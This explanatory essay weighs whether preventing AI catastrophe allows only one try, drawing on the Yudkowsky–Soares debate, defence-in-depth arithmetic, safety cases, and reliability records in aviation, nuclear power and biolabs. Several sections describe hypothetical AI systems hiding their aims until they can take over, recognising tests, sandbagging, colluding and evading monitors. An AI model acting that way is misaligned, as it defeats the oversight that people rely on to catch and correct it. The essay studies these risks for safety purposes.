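In *More Was Possible* (2025), a review of the book, Clara Collier argues that its case depends on a sudden jump in AI ability. Yudkowsky denies that it does. In the book's fictional scenario, an AI system called Sable forms its plan to escape during a single overnight run. In a later exchange, Collier asks why lessons from earlier models wouldn't help to contain Sable if it is only doing more of what they did. She also questions the second premise. Whether an AI system can take over the world depends partly on how people and other AI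 systems respond, so no fixed level of intelligence is enough. There may be a wide range of ability in which AI systems outdo human experts but still cannot defeat everyone, partly because some of the plans in such stories would need slow physical experiments. What people do while AI systems are in that range could decide the outcome.

Collier agrees that there is an unacceptably high chance that everyone might die, but disputes that it is certain. *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, another review, makes a similar objection. Its author sympathizes with the claim that superintelligence built with today's techniques would kill everyone, but complains that Yudkowsky and Soares often leave out the condition about today's techniques.

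In the discussion of Yudkowsky's essay, the alignment researcher Sam Marks describes each new level of capability as carrying some chance of an irreversible catastrophe, which work on weaker systems can change. Steady progress in that work is compatible with very different total risks. Suppose there are ten levels and the first carries a 2% risk. If preparation halves the risk at each further level, the total risk is about 4%. If preparation only keeps pace with the growing danger, the risk stays at 2% per level and the total is 18%. If the danger outruns preparation and the risk grows by half at each level, the total is 96%.

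### A smooth path still has a last step

Max Harms, an alignment researcher, replied to Collier in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025) that people can learn a great deal beforehand and still get only one attempt. If astronomers discovered a large asteroid shortly before it would hit Earth, engineers could use the many lessons from earlier spacecraft to try to deflect it, but everyone would die if the mission failed. Similarly, catching a weaker AI system in a failed takeover might provide useful information, but not experience with a system that could succeed. Another reader of Yudkowsky's essay pointed out that the number of attempts at deflecting an asteroid depends on how early people see it coming. With ten years' notice, they could send a second mission if the first one missed.

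The speed of progress therefore matters as well as its smoothness. Yudkowsky writes that German battalions crossed the French border one after another, but France could not rebuild its fortifications between them. A reader with a background in control theory added that a system is lost when it drifts off course faster than anyone can correct it. Barak expected useful gaps between generations based on a trend in which the length of tasks that AI can do roughly quadruples every year. At the pace METR measured in November 2026, that length would grow tenfold in a year. A safety method that took a year to develop would then have to work on systems that could handle tasks ten times as long as the systems it was designed for could. Even if abilities that are harder to test grow more slowly, the faster pace weakens the argument that there will be plenty of time to learn from each generation.

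Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the forecast *AI 2027*, agrees with Barak that progress will be fairly continuous but expects it to be fast. He would be more hopeful if he expected AI systems to seize their developers' data centres and get caught several times before one could take over the world, but he does not expect even one such case first. AI systems got out of their test environments in 2026, so serious failures have become visible, as Barak predicted. It is unclear whether these failures resemble a takeover.

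Small failures are a good guide to large ones only if both have the same causes. If failures ten times as costly were always ten times rarer, then 1,000 failures a year that each cost more than $1 million would imply about one a year that costs more than $1 billion, and halving the small ones would halve the large ones too. A deliberate takeover need not follow this pattern. Developers might train away nearly all the careless errors without affecting a system that was deliberately behaving well until it could take over. Frequent small failures would also not show that large ones had become rare, because they might only mean that the methods of preventing failures work badly. A commenter on Barak's review said that present methods make failures less probable without limiting their size.

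There may be more than one critical try. Kokotajlo expects a series of AI generations, each helping to build the next, and several of them may be both new and dangerous. If two tries each have an independent one-third chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails is 56%.

### How alike the systems are

Kokotajlo treats "first" as a matter of degree. The first rocket to reach orbit was exposed to conditions that no earlier rocket had been. Launching a capsule identical to ten that have already carried astronauts to a space station and back is hardly a first try, even if the astronauts are new. The first AI system able to win could be close to either case.

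In the discussion of Barak's review, AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris accepts that a system whose mistakes can kill everyone differs from one whose mistakes cannot, but he says the two may be alike in the ways that matter. He compares this to a machine built in America, which usually works in Australia. Yudkowsky and Soares answer with the example of Newton's laws, which had passed a huge number of tests but are wrong for objects moving at close to the speed of light. Before Einstein, the only signs of this were a few small anomalies, such as a slight discrepancy in Mercury's orbit. Both comparisons are accurate, but neither shows whether AI is more like the machine or Newton's laws.

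The risk depends on the number of changes between the last safe test and the first system that could win, as well as their size. If developers' methods have a 95% chance of handling any one change, they have a 90% chance of handling two and a 60% chance of handling ten. Kokotajlo thinks companies are likely to make many changes at once, because they tend to test several improvements separately on a small scale, then combine them in a much larger system. The calculation assumes that a single unsolved problem is fatal, which would not be true if another safeguard could catch it.

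Barak argues that if superintelligence needs an entirely new design, it will take longer to arrive, so people should worry less about the present kind of AI. But one commenter replied that a new design could build on existing models and might arrive at any time. Barak also believes that current alignment methods will not work on much stronger systems and that researchers must invent new ones. He is optimistic that they will notice when a method has stopped working while there is still time to replace it.

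People can gather some evidence now about whether control methods will work on stronger models. Another commenter proposed that developers should get failures such as lying and deleting users' code close to zero in their existing models before building stronger ones. If developers cannot control a system that cannot defeat them, they have little reason to trust the same methods with one that could. Success would not prove that those methods would still work later.

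### An AI that waits until it can win

Car tests are reliable partly because a car does not detect whether it is being tested. Kokotajlo describes a hypothetical space capsule whose software contains a switch that must be on in every test and off whenever astronauts are aboard. The switch affects many other parts of the program, and nobody is allowed to read the code. Engineers could test the capsule for years and still not know how it would behave with people inside. Developers would have a similar problem with an AI system that can tell tests from real opportunities.

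Developers can try to trick a system into thinking it could win, then see what it does. Yudkowsky and Soares object that this works only on systems weak enough to be fooled. Hearing about a weapon is also different from having built one and understood it in detail. Researchers might instead look inside the system for signs of bad intentions. A participant in the discussion of Yudkowsky's essay places much of their remaining hope in this approach, since it could catch an otherwise fatal failure while people can still recover. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that using lessons from weaker minds to read a stronger one relies on an untested theory of how minds change as they grow.

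A commenter on Barak's review proposed a simple model that shows how a gradual increase in power can lead to a sudden change in behaviour. Suppose an AI system's chance of taking over rises by one percentage point a day, and it will try as soon as it thinks its chance is 23%. It behaves perfectly for 22 days and attacks on the 23rd. If developers can trick it into overestimating its chance by five points, it will attack on day 18, and they will run an 18% risk of losing everything in order to learn from the attempt. If the system instead waits until it thinks its chance is 99%, the same trick will make it attack on day 94, when its real chance is 94%. In practice, developers would know neither the threshold nor the system's real chance.

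How long an AI system would wait before trying to take over depends on what it wants. One that expects its successors to have different goals may prefer a 10% chance of success now to no chance later. Such an early attempt would probably fail and give people a warning. A system that values a later model's takeover as much as its own can wait. Barak thinks it unlikely that a model would both care only about taking over the world and identify so closely with its successors. Ryan Greenblatt, who studies how to control AI systems that hide their aims, finds such alliances plausible enough to worry about. In his example, any system above one level of ability can hide its intentions reliably, but systems can take over only at a much higher level. Researchers could then study only the systems that were bad at hiding, and their methods would have to work on every system up to the level at which takeover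 becomes possible.

Barak and his colleagues have observed some tendency towards covert action in current models, so researchers already have something to study. This supports his view that bad intentions show up early. The support is weaker than it looks, because researchers only catch the models that fail to hide. However, a misaligned system that cheats on its tasks or misapplies its training, without any plan to seize power, has no reason to behave better during tests. One reader therefore thinks the dispute depends on how often failed alignment would produce a schemer, a system that hides such a plan. If it seldom would, most failures would be visible, and people could recover from them.

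### Whether other AIs would stand in the way

The one-try argument is simplest if a single AI system could defeat everyone else. Carlsmith calls this ability a decisive strategic advantage, and he also considers cases where several systems have it only as a group.

| Who could defeat humanity | What disaster would require | How people might prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| One AI system alone | That system tries | Keep the rest of the world strong enough to stop any single system |
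| Several systems that can coordinate | All of them agree to try | Cut off their means of coordinating, and rely less on AI for defence |
| Several systems acting separately within a short time | Many seek power at about the same time | Very hard, since they need not communicate |
| Several systems acting separately over a long time | Many seek power, and people fail to correct each case | Deal with each case before the next one arises |

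Carlsmith thinks people should try to ensure that no single AI system can ever take over the world. If several companies often release new models with only modest gains, each new model would face rivals nearly as strong as itself, as in Dung's multipolar world. But the methods that protect against a single system can make a group of systems dangerous. To stop a superintelligent hacker, people might need a superintelligent defender, and the two together might then be able to defeat everyone else. Carlsmith thinks some group of AI systems will probably be able to do this eventually if development continues unchecked.

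AI systems that could win together may still be unable to plan a joint attack if they cannot communicate without people noticing. Carlsmith thinks preventing secret communication could be an important defence against systems only somewhat more capable than humans, but he is less hopeful about far more capable ones. Systems could also act at the same time without a joint plan. A war might give many of them an opening at once, or one might rebel and others join in because they expect it to win.

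Yudkowsky replies that a scheme in which AI systems police one another would also have to work the first time. He also expects superintelligent systems to strike a bargain that leaves people with nothing, because each could gain more that way than by keeping the peace for humanity's sake. He is right that nobody can fully test such a scheme in advance, but for it to fail, several systems must turn against people instead of one. If four AI guards each had a 20% chance of joining a rebellion and decided independently, the chance that all four would join would be 0.16%. If all four were copies of the same model, that chance could be as high as 20%.

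## Do several imperfect safeguards add up to a reliable one, and can this be tested?

Several weak safeguards, whether AI guards or any other kind, can add up to a very reliable defence, but only if they tend to fail on different occasions. It is hard to test whether they do.

### Layers with holes

Using several safeguards at once is called defence in depth, and safety engineers often picture it with the Swiss cheese model. Each safeguard is a slice of cheese, and the holes are the conditions in which it fails. An accident happens only when the holes in every slice line up.

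Suppose a company has three safeguards against agents that try to leave a test environment, and each one misses one attempt in ten. If they fail independently, 1/10 × 1/10 × 1/10, or one attempt in 1,000, gets through. Now suppose that a tenth of each safeguard's failures come from a shared cause, such as a power cut that disables all three. This cause lets one attempt in 100 through by itself. For the other 99, each safeguard has a one in eleven chance of failing for reasons of its own, which keeps its total failure rate at one in ten. The chance that an attempt gets through is then

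1/100 + 99/100 × (1/11)³ ≈ 0.0107, or about one in 93.

Engineers call this a common-cause failure. It lets more than ten times as many attempts through the company's defences, even though each safeguard is as good as before. Adding a fourth safeguard with the same weakness would barely help, since about one attempt in 99 would still get through. Halving the chance of the shared failure instead would reduce the rate to about one in 170.

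McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, give floods and loss of cooling as typical common causes of failure in older industries. For AI they worry most about training data, because two supposedly different models trained on the same data will probably have similar limitations. They are therefore sceptical of plans for AI to guard AI, unless the guard is a different model with different training data.

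Safeguards can also fail together even when no single event causes the failures. Knight and Leveson collected 27 versions of the same program and ran them on a million inputs. The versions failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, so two typical versions that failed independently would fail together about once in two million inputs. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) reports far more joint failures than independence predicts. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives two reasons: different programmers make similar mistakes, and some inputs are hard for everyone, so when one version fails on an input, another is more likely to fail on it too.

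Hard cases can have a large effect. Suppose one escape attempt in ten is hard to stop, and each of the three safeguards misses 55% of the hard attempts and 5% of the easy ones. Each safeguard still misses 10% of attempts overall, but about one attempt in 60 gets past all three, even if their failures are otherwise independent.

Extra layers can still be useful. In their research review *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini find clear evidence that using several different versions of a program gives some gain in reliability over using one. But multiplying the layers' failure rates together does not give a trustworthy estimate of how often they will all fail at once.

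### What alignment techniques have in common

Leonard Dung and the machine-learning researcher Florian Mai have looked for shared weaknesses in the methods that developers use, or might use, to make AI behave well. Dung and Mai (2026), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, compare seven techniques:

- **Human feedback** is the standard method of rewarding answers that people rate highly.
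- **AI feedback** replaces the human raters with an AI system that follows written rules.
- **Weak-to-strong training** has a weaker supervisor train a stronger model, in the hope that the model will end up better than its supervisor.
- **Debate** has two models argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge.
- **Representation engineering** finds patterns inside a model that go with concepts such as honesty, and alters them.
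- **Iterated amplification** has a person split a hard task into parts for weaker AI systems, then trains a stronger system on the combined result.
- **Scientist AI** is a proposed system that would explain and predict things without pursuing goals of its own.

They then ask which of these would be at risk under seven conditions.

| Condition | Techniques at risk | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Developers will not accept the cost of the technique | Iterated amplification, Scientist AI | Debate |
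| AI becomes extremely capable, or improves in sudden jumps | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Models learn early in training to fake good behaviour | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, representation engineering | Iterated amplification |
| AI systems collude with one another | AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Iterated amplification, Scientist AI |
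| Training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave widely | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | None |
| Judging work is not much easier than doing it | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | None |
| Training in good behaviour carries over to new situations in dangerous ways | All except Scientist AI | None |

Iterated amplification is marked unclear in two rows because Dung and Mai contradict themselves. Their table lists it as not prone to deception or collusion, but they warn in the text that it may be prone to both.

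The three cheapest techniques (human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training) share five of the seven conditions. If a developer used all three, any one of those five conditions could defeat them all. The overlap isn't surprising, since all three adjust a model at the end of the same basic training process. Debate and representation engineering share only one condition, so Dung and Mai recommend research on combining them, though they know of no demonstration of debate in a leading general-purpose model. They also cite an experiment by Hubinger and colleagues in which three standard training methods together failed to remove a bad behaviour that appeared only in response to a particular trigger.

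The comparison rests on the judgement of two researchers, who call it highly exploratory. "At risk" means only that a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing under that condition, so two techniques could share a condition and still fail on different occasions. The researchers don't estimate how likely each condition is, and they leave out monitoring, isolation and shutdown, which have quite different weaknesses. For example, cutting a model off from the internet works just as well even if judging work turns out to be as hard as doing it. The paper is therefore a good reason to distrust a combination of similar training methods, but a much weaker reason to distrust defence in depth as a whole.

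### When someone is looking for the holes

In ordinary accidents, safeguards all fail together by chance, but an intelligent adversary, human or AI, can make this happen on purpose. In the example of hard and easy attempts, one attempt in 60 gets past all three safeguards because only a tenth of attempts are hard. If an attacker learns which attempts are hard and makes only those, one in six will get through, even though the safeguards are no worse than before. An attacker may also create a new common cause of failure, for instance by bribing the one administrator who can switch off all three safeguards.

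Studying how safeguards fail together is worthwhile even if a clever enough adversary can always make them do so. Beating three unlike safeguards at once takes more knowledge and effort than beating one, and no real attacker has unlimited amounts of either. But a failure rate measured against today's attackers may not hold against better ones. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) cites findings that monitoring becomes less reliable when AI agents know about it, and that agents can hide their coordination from observers.

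### What a clean record proves

A company could skip the theory, put all its safeguards in place and count how often something gets past them. As with years of survival, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)^n, where p is now the failure rate per trial. Statisticians usually take as an upper bound the value of p that would make such a clean run only 5% likely. For small failure rates, this works out at

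95% upper bound ≈ 3/n

If 300 trials produce no failures, the failure rate is probably below 1%. Showing that it is probably below one in a million takes about three million trials with no failures, or about 4.7 million if one fails.

One advantage with AI is that developers can run many copies of a model at once. Three million trials of an hour each would take 342 years one after another, but only about four months with 1,000 copies. The trials must resemble real use, though, and someone has to check whether each one was really free of failures. Retraining the model also weakens the earlier evidence. Littlewood and Strigini note that an attempt to fix one fault can introduce a worse one, and that the only way to be confident it hasn't is to run the new version for a long time. Parallel trials can't measure the risk of human extinction, because nobody can run copies of the world. Showing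 by experience alone that this risk is below 0.005% a year, the level that gives a 95% chance of surviving 1,000 years, would take 60,000 years of survival.

Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, did this calculation for software that people's lives depend on. Their target was one failure in a billion ten-hour missions. At that rate, testing one copy of the system would take more than a million years to produce a single failure, and testing 10,000 copies would take 114 years. Extrapolating from the rate at which engineers find and fix bugs does not help much either. For one program they examined, the trend implied that engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

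They also showed why combining several programs does not solve the problem. Suppose three programs vote on every decision, so that the system fails only if at least two are wrong together, and that each program fails once in 10,000 hours. If they fail independently, the system should fail about three times in 100 million hours. But if shared faults make it fail once in 100,000 hours, a year of testing would still have a 92% chance of showing no joint failure. Engineers who took that result as proof of independence would think the system over 300 times more reliable than it is.

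Independence is much easier to check when safeguards are weak. If the company's three safeguards together withstood about 280 attempts without a failure, that would be enough to rule out a failure rate of one in 93. But the more reliable a combination needs to be, the longer it takes to discover that its parts fail together.

Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion. If an observer knows nothing about a program beforehand and watches it run for t hours without a failure, they should put the chance that it runs for another T hours without one at t/(t + T). After 1,000 hours without a failure, it has an even chance of running another 1,000 and about a 0.1% chance of running another million. To be more confident, the observer must already have strong reasons to trust the program. A developer's good record gives some reason for trust, but not a very powerful one. By a similar formula,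 if all n products made by a method have been safe, the chance that the next will be safe is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten safe products, there is still an 8% chance that the eleventh won't be. This assumes the new product is like the old ones, which is doubtful for a new generation of AI.

Testing is still very useful when safeguards are less reliable, as AI safeguards have been so far. McDermid and colleagues note that safety engineering commonly aims for one failure in a million or fewer, whereas in tests of AI models, tens of percent of attempts to get round refusals succeed. A few dozen trials are enough to detect a failure rate that high.

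### When a model can recognise a test

This arithmetic assumes that a system behaves the same way in tests as in use, which would be false of a misaligned AI system that waits to misbehave until it can succeed. Suppose a model recognises 99% of tests and always behaves well when it does. Only 30,000 of three million clean trials then show how it behaves in real use, and the upper bound on its failure rate rises from one in a million to one in 10,000. If it recognises every test, the trials provide no evidence about its behaviour in use, and the developer will not know which of these cases applies.

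Großmann describes an experiment in which Deckenbach and colleagues trained models on texts about how evaluations work. The models then refused harmful requests more often on safety tests, which suggests that knowing about tests can make a model look safer than it is. The effect could be larger or smaller in ordinary models, which aren't deliberately given this knowledge.

### What mathematics rules out

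A proof would avoid these problems, since it could cover every possible input without anyone having to try them all. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, show that no general procedure can decide correctly, for every program and every input, whether running the program will harm people. They rely on a famous result of Alan Turing's, that no procedure can decide for every program whether it will eventually stop or run for ever. The proof is short:

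1. Suppose that someone had a perfect harm checker.
2. Take any program, and write a new one that first runs it in isolation and then, if it ever stops, does something harmful.
3. The new program does harm if, and only if, the original program stops.
4. The harm checker could therefore tell whether any program stops. Turing proved that this is impossible, so there is no perfect harm checker.

Alfonseca and colleagues apply this to AI by assuming that a superintelligent machine could run any program. They conclude that no algorithm can solve the containment problem in general.

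The theorem is correct, but it does not show that any particular system is impossible to contain, as the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge (CSER) explained in its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is entirely predictable. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can settle every mathematical statement. Developers need to check only the system they have built, and they can design it to be easier to check. CSER also doubts that a very capable AI system would need to run arbitrary programs, because the problems people want it to solve are not arbitrary.

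The theorem also concerns an unusually demanding kind of containment, which must stop the machine when it would do harm and only then. A more cautious checker could block every program it cannot prove harmless. It would never let a harmful program through, but it would also block many harmless ones. A timer that switches the machine off after an hour limits the damage without predicting anything. Alfonseca and colleagues accept that approximate methods might make the error rate arbitrarily small, though never zero.

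Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, describe a way to guarantee that a model releases no unacceptable output. A second program, the judge, checks each of the model's outputs and replaces any it rejects with one known to be acceptable. The guarantee holds as long as both programs always finish, which a time limit can ensure. If the model works in a loop, as agents do, the guarantee can fail unless the loop is limited too. Writing a judge that recognises harm is harder, and Melo and colleagues do not claim to have done it.

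In practice, the number of possible inputs is a more serious obstacle than Turing's result. Someone could in principle check a finite model on every possible input, but an input of just 300 bits (fewer than 40 ordinary characters) has about 2 × 10^90 possible values, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Some methods avoid checking every input, but Großmann surveys results showing that even simple properties of some neural networks are extremely hard to verify in the worst case. In one of these results, Ball and colleagues construct models for which no efficient filter can tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Like the theorem about harm, these results leave open whether a particular system designed to be checked would be much easier to verify.

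A proof also applies only to a description of a system and its surroundings, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that the description may be wrong. For example, a proof that an agent cannot send data over a network does not protect against a technician plugging in the wrong cable. Proof is therefore most promising for small, well-understood parts of the defences, such as the code that cuts a network connection. Researchers have already verified that an operating system correctly implements its design, according to CSER. But nobody has a comparable description of "harm to people" to verify an AI model against.

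### Safety cases

If neither tests nor proofs are enough, developers can still set out all their evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the practice to Britain's nuclear industry, which formally adopted it in 1965. Besides test scores, which show how often a model failed at certain tasks, a safety case must explain what harm the model could do, why the tests are a good guide to real use, and which safeguards would catch a failure. Reviewers can then challenge each step, and may notice that two supposedly separate safeguards depend on the same assumption.

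McDermid and colleagues describe four arguments that a safety case for AI might make:

- The model is unable to cause a catastrophe.
- Control measures would stop it.
- It could cause a catastrophe but reliably behaves as its developers intend.
- A trustworthy AI adviser judges it to be safe.

They consider the last the most prone to shared failures, particularly if the model has learned to game its evaluation.

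Organizing evidence better does not make it stronger. Littlewood and Strigini calculated that a good development record and a long test without failures together justify more confidence than either alone, but not dramatically more. Feakins and colleagues complain that AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" but little of the practice behind it. Most AI safety cases are based on testers finding nothing wrong with a finished model. Aerospace engineers rely on careful decisions throughout development, and test flights are only one part of their argument. Without a record of such decisions, a safety case can become what critics call "paper safety", a document that confirms a decision already made.

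In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro was unable to do severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. According to the safety case, a model would have to be both as stealthy as the most skilled humans and sufficiently aware of its own situation to do such harm, so lacking either ability would rule it out. DeepMind's tests suggested that Gemini lacked both.

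Six outside reviewers spent about four person-months examining this case. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) praises it as unusually explicit but finds its scope unclear. The case did not define severe harm or say whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and controls products such as Android and Gmail. The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on releasing the model or had written it as research.

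The reviewers also challenged the claim that severe harm requires exceptional stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after faulty code sent over four million orders to the market in 45 minutes. In both cases a single bad change got through ordinary controls, though nobody was trying to hide it. The Knight Capital loss is below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm, but the CrowdStrike example is strong. If an honest mistake can do that much damage, a saboteur who needs to succeed only once may not need exceptional stealth.

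The reviewers judged the test results to be moderate evidence that Gemini did badly on the tasks DeepMind had designed, and only weak evidence that it lacked the dangerous abilities in real use. DeepMind had not ruled out sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. Sandbagging is a possible common-cause failure in the argument because it could make both sets of results misleading at once. The two missing abilities may therefore not be separate barriers.

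Barrett and colleagues did not find that Gemini was dangerous, and they attribute the gaps to the state of the field more than to DeepMind. They had little contact with the company, so some of the missing analysis may exist in private. They also held the case to the standard for a deployment decision, which may not have been its purpose. Their most useful method was to write "counter-cases", full arguments that the safety case was inadequate. McDermid and colleagues see merit in having critics write such a rival document, though Feakins and colleagues note that Britain's Ministry of Defence considered a similar idea and rejected it. The four person-months allowed only one round of comments, and the reviewers leave open whether anyone could do such a review fast enough for companies in a hurry to release their models.

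## How reliable have other dangerous technologies become?

Airlines, nuclear power companies and laboratories that handle deadly germs have spent decades trying to prevent rare disasters. Airlines have the best safety record, and it is also the best measured. Nuclear reactors have melted down more often than an early official study predicted. Nobody knows how often dangerous germs escape, because there is no complete count of escapes or even of laboratories.

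### Air travel

The International Air Transport Association (IATA, 2026) counted one fatal accident for every 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016 and one for every 5.6 million in 2021–2025, a decline of about 5% a year. In the earlier example, a yearly risk that started at 1% and fell at that pace left humanity an 82% chance of surviving forever. Airlines have shown that a real industry can sustain such a decline for about a decade, but not that anyone could sustain it for centuries.

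Airlines have one fatal accident per 5.6 million flights, which is better than 99.9999% reliability. But they made 38.7 million flights in 2025, and eight of those ended in fatal accidents that killed 394 people on board. The average over the past five years was six fatal accidents a year. That is an excellent record for an industry that can survive its accidents, but it would be far too many for a technology if society could not recover from even one.

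Several practices helped make aviation this reliable. Pilots and airlines report incidents that did no harm as well as crashes. An international treaty makes governments, not airlines, responsible for investigating accidents. Regulators must approve a new type of aircraft before it carries passengers. Airlines then fly that type for decades with small changes, so a lesson from one crash applies to thousands of similar aircraft. Airports use lights and masts that break off when an aircraft hits them, which limits the harm from failures. IATA believes that rigid obstacles near runways have probably turned some survivable accidents into fatal ones.

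It is harder to say how much each practice contributes. Airlines that pass IATA's safety audit had 0.98 accidents per million flights in 2025, against 2.55 for the rest, but well-run airlines may also be more willing to undergo an audit. The evidence on whether investigations prevent accidents is mixed. For accidents from 2019 to 2023, governments completed only 63% of their reports as the treaty requires. African governments completed 19%, and African airlines have the highest accident rate. But a group of former Soviet republics completed 81%, the most of any region, while governments in North Asia completed 67%. Airlines from the former Soviet group still have about twelve times as many accidents per flight as North Asian airlines.

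### Nuclear reactors

Reactor designers most want to prevent core damage, in which the fuel overheats so badly that it could release dangerous amounts of radioactivity. They estimate its probability with probabilistic risk assessment. Analysts list the chains of failures that could damage the core, estimate how likely each chain is, and add up the results. In 1975 an official American study used this method to predict one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year).

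*Severe Nuclear Accidents and Learning Effects* (Rose and Sweeting, 2018) counted four core melts in 14,766 reactor-years at the world's power stations up to 2011, or about one every 3,700 reactor-years. If the prediction had been right for all of those reactors, the chance of four or more melts would have been under 1%. But the prediction was for American reactors, which had one core melt in about 3,800 reactor-years, at Three Mile Island in 1979. The predicted rate gave a 17% chance of at least one melt in that time, so the American record alone is too short to show that the prediction was wrong.

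| Source of the figure | Reactor-years per core-damage accident | Average gap between accidents with 443 reactors |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction for American reactors, 1975 | 20,000 | 45 years |
| World record up to 2011 | 3,700 | 8 years |
| Recent calculations for American reactors (median) | 20,000 | 45 years |
| Calculations for new designs | 500,000 to 25 million | 1,100 to 56,000 years |

The two lower rows come from Siu, Stutzke and colleagues (2016), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking*, a report by the American nuclear regulator. They reject the simple method of dividing accidents by reactor-years because it treats the Chernobyl reactor and a modern American one as interchangeable and ignores the changes that operators made after each accident. That objection is reasonable, but calculated rates leave out whatever the analysts did not think of. Analysts began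 to model fires in detail only after a serious one at the Browns Ferry plant in 1975. They paid little attention to reactors running at low power or shut down until a French study in 1990 showed that these could be about as dangerous as reactors at full power. Experience also cannot confirm the figures for new designs. By the rule for clean records given earlier, showing that a design has less than one accident in 500,000 reactor-years would take 1.5 million reactor-years without one, or about 3,400 years of running as many reactors as the world has now.

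At Fukushima in 2011, one tsunami caused three reactors to melt down. Rose and Sweeting count this common-cause failure as one accident. Counting it as three would raise the world rate to one in 2,500.

They also used lists of smaller accidents to check whether operators learn from experience. In a list of 99, the yearly accident rate per reactor fell from 1% in 1963 to 0.4% in 2010. A shorter list of 16 showed no clear improvement after the first few years. The counts themselves are doubtful, because the United States had 54 known accidents when the rate in other countries would imply about 15. Either American reactors were less safe or a larger share of their accidents became known.

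Reactors also have physical barriers that limit the harm once the core is damaged. The accident at Three Mile Island released about 0.55 terabecquerels of radioactive iodine, while Chernobyl released 1.2 million, over two million times as much. One important difference was that Three Mile Island had a strong containment building around the reactor and Chernobyl had nothing comparable. Some newer reactors also have a core catcher, a heat-resistant structure under the reactor vessel. If molten fuel burns through the vessel, the core catcher is meant to spread it out and cool it before it can melt through the foundations. No reactor with a core catcher has melted down, so its performance in a real accident is unknown.

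### Germs that escape from laboratories

On 2 April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, a Soviet city of 1.2 million people, and drifted south on the wind. At least 66 people died. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the KGB confiscated the hospital records.

Outside scientists could not investigate in the city until 1992. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) reconstructed the events from gravestones, autopsy notes and interviews with families. Nearly all the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip that ran about 4 km from the laboratory. Some who lived elsewhere had attended military classes inside the strip, starting on 2 April. Airport weather records showed that the wind blew along the strip that day but rarely during the rest of the month. Livestock died in villages up to 50 km away in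 the same direction.

Meselson and colleagues estimated that between a few milligrams and nearly a gram of spores had escaped. They could not find out why, so the secrecy kept other laboratories from learning how to prevent a similar accident. It also misdirected part of the response. Doctors confirmed anthrax nine days after the release, and health workers vaccinated about 47,000 people, but officials also burned uninspected meat at checkpoints. The outbreak died out because people do not catch anthrax from one another.

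Later records are more open but still poor. *Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021* (Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues, 2023) found published reports of 309 infections, eight of them fatal, and 16 escapes. Procedural errors, such as using the wrong protective equipment, caused 69% of the infections. Most infections happened during work with fairly mild germs, and only about 14% clearly involved the two most dangerous categories. *Risk factors and mitigation strategies of laboratory-acquired infections* (Dhawan, Muluneh and colleagues, 2025) found 712 infections between 2000 and 2024. Three extra years can hardly explain such a large increase, so the totals must depend heavily on where researchers look.

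Nobody can turn such counts into a failure rate. Few countries require laboratories to report accidents, according to Chatham House's *Laboratory accidents and biocontainment breaches*. *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* (Garbuglia, Zulian and colleagues, 2026) reports that estimates of the number of laboratories at the highest containment level range from 43 to 110. A single escape can also do more harm than all the others combined. Garbuglia and colleagues link a 2019 outbreak of brucellosis, a bacterial disease, in the Chinese city of Lanzhou to expired disinfectant. The city had reported 10,528 cases by the end of November 2020.

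The United States has better figures for the laboratories it licenses to hold certain dangerous germs and toxins. The Federal Select Agent Program inspects these laboratories, and the FBI checks everyone who will have access. In 2024 the programme received 273 reports of releases, a term that includes exposures of workers, and none led to illness. It knows of no deaths among workers at regulated laboratories since it began in 2003, and of no illness among the public from their work. Physical barriers such as the biological safety cabinet also help. The cabinet, which dates from 1958, draws air away from the worker and filters out germs. *A Review of Accidental Aerosol Generation in Laboratories and Laboratory-associated Infections* describes it as a pivotal advance. Many American laboratory rules were responses to specific events, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight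 of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity*.

### Are accidents inevitable?

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have serious accidents however careful their operators are. These systems are complex, so their parts can affect one another in ways nobody planned, and tightly coupled, so one failure leads to the next before anyone can step in. At Three Mile Island, for example, a maintenance tag covered an indicator light, and the operators did not notice that an important valve was closed. Each mistake was small, and nobody had foreseen the combination. Perrow argued that adding safeguards may not help, because each one is another part that can interact with the rest.

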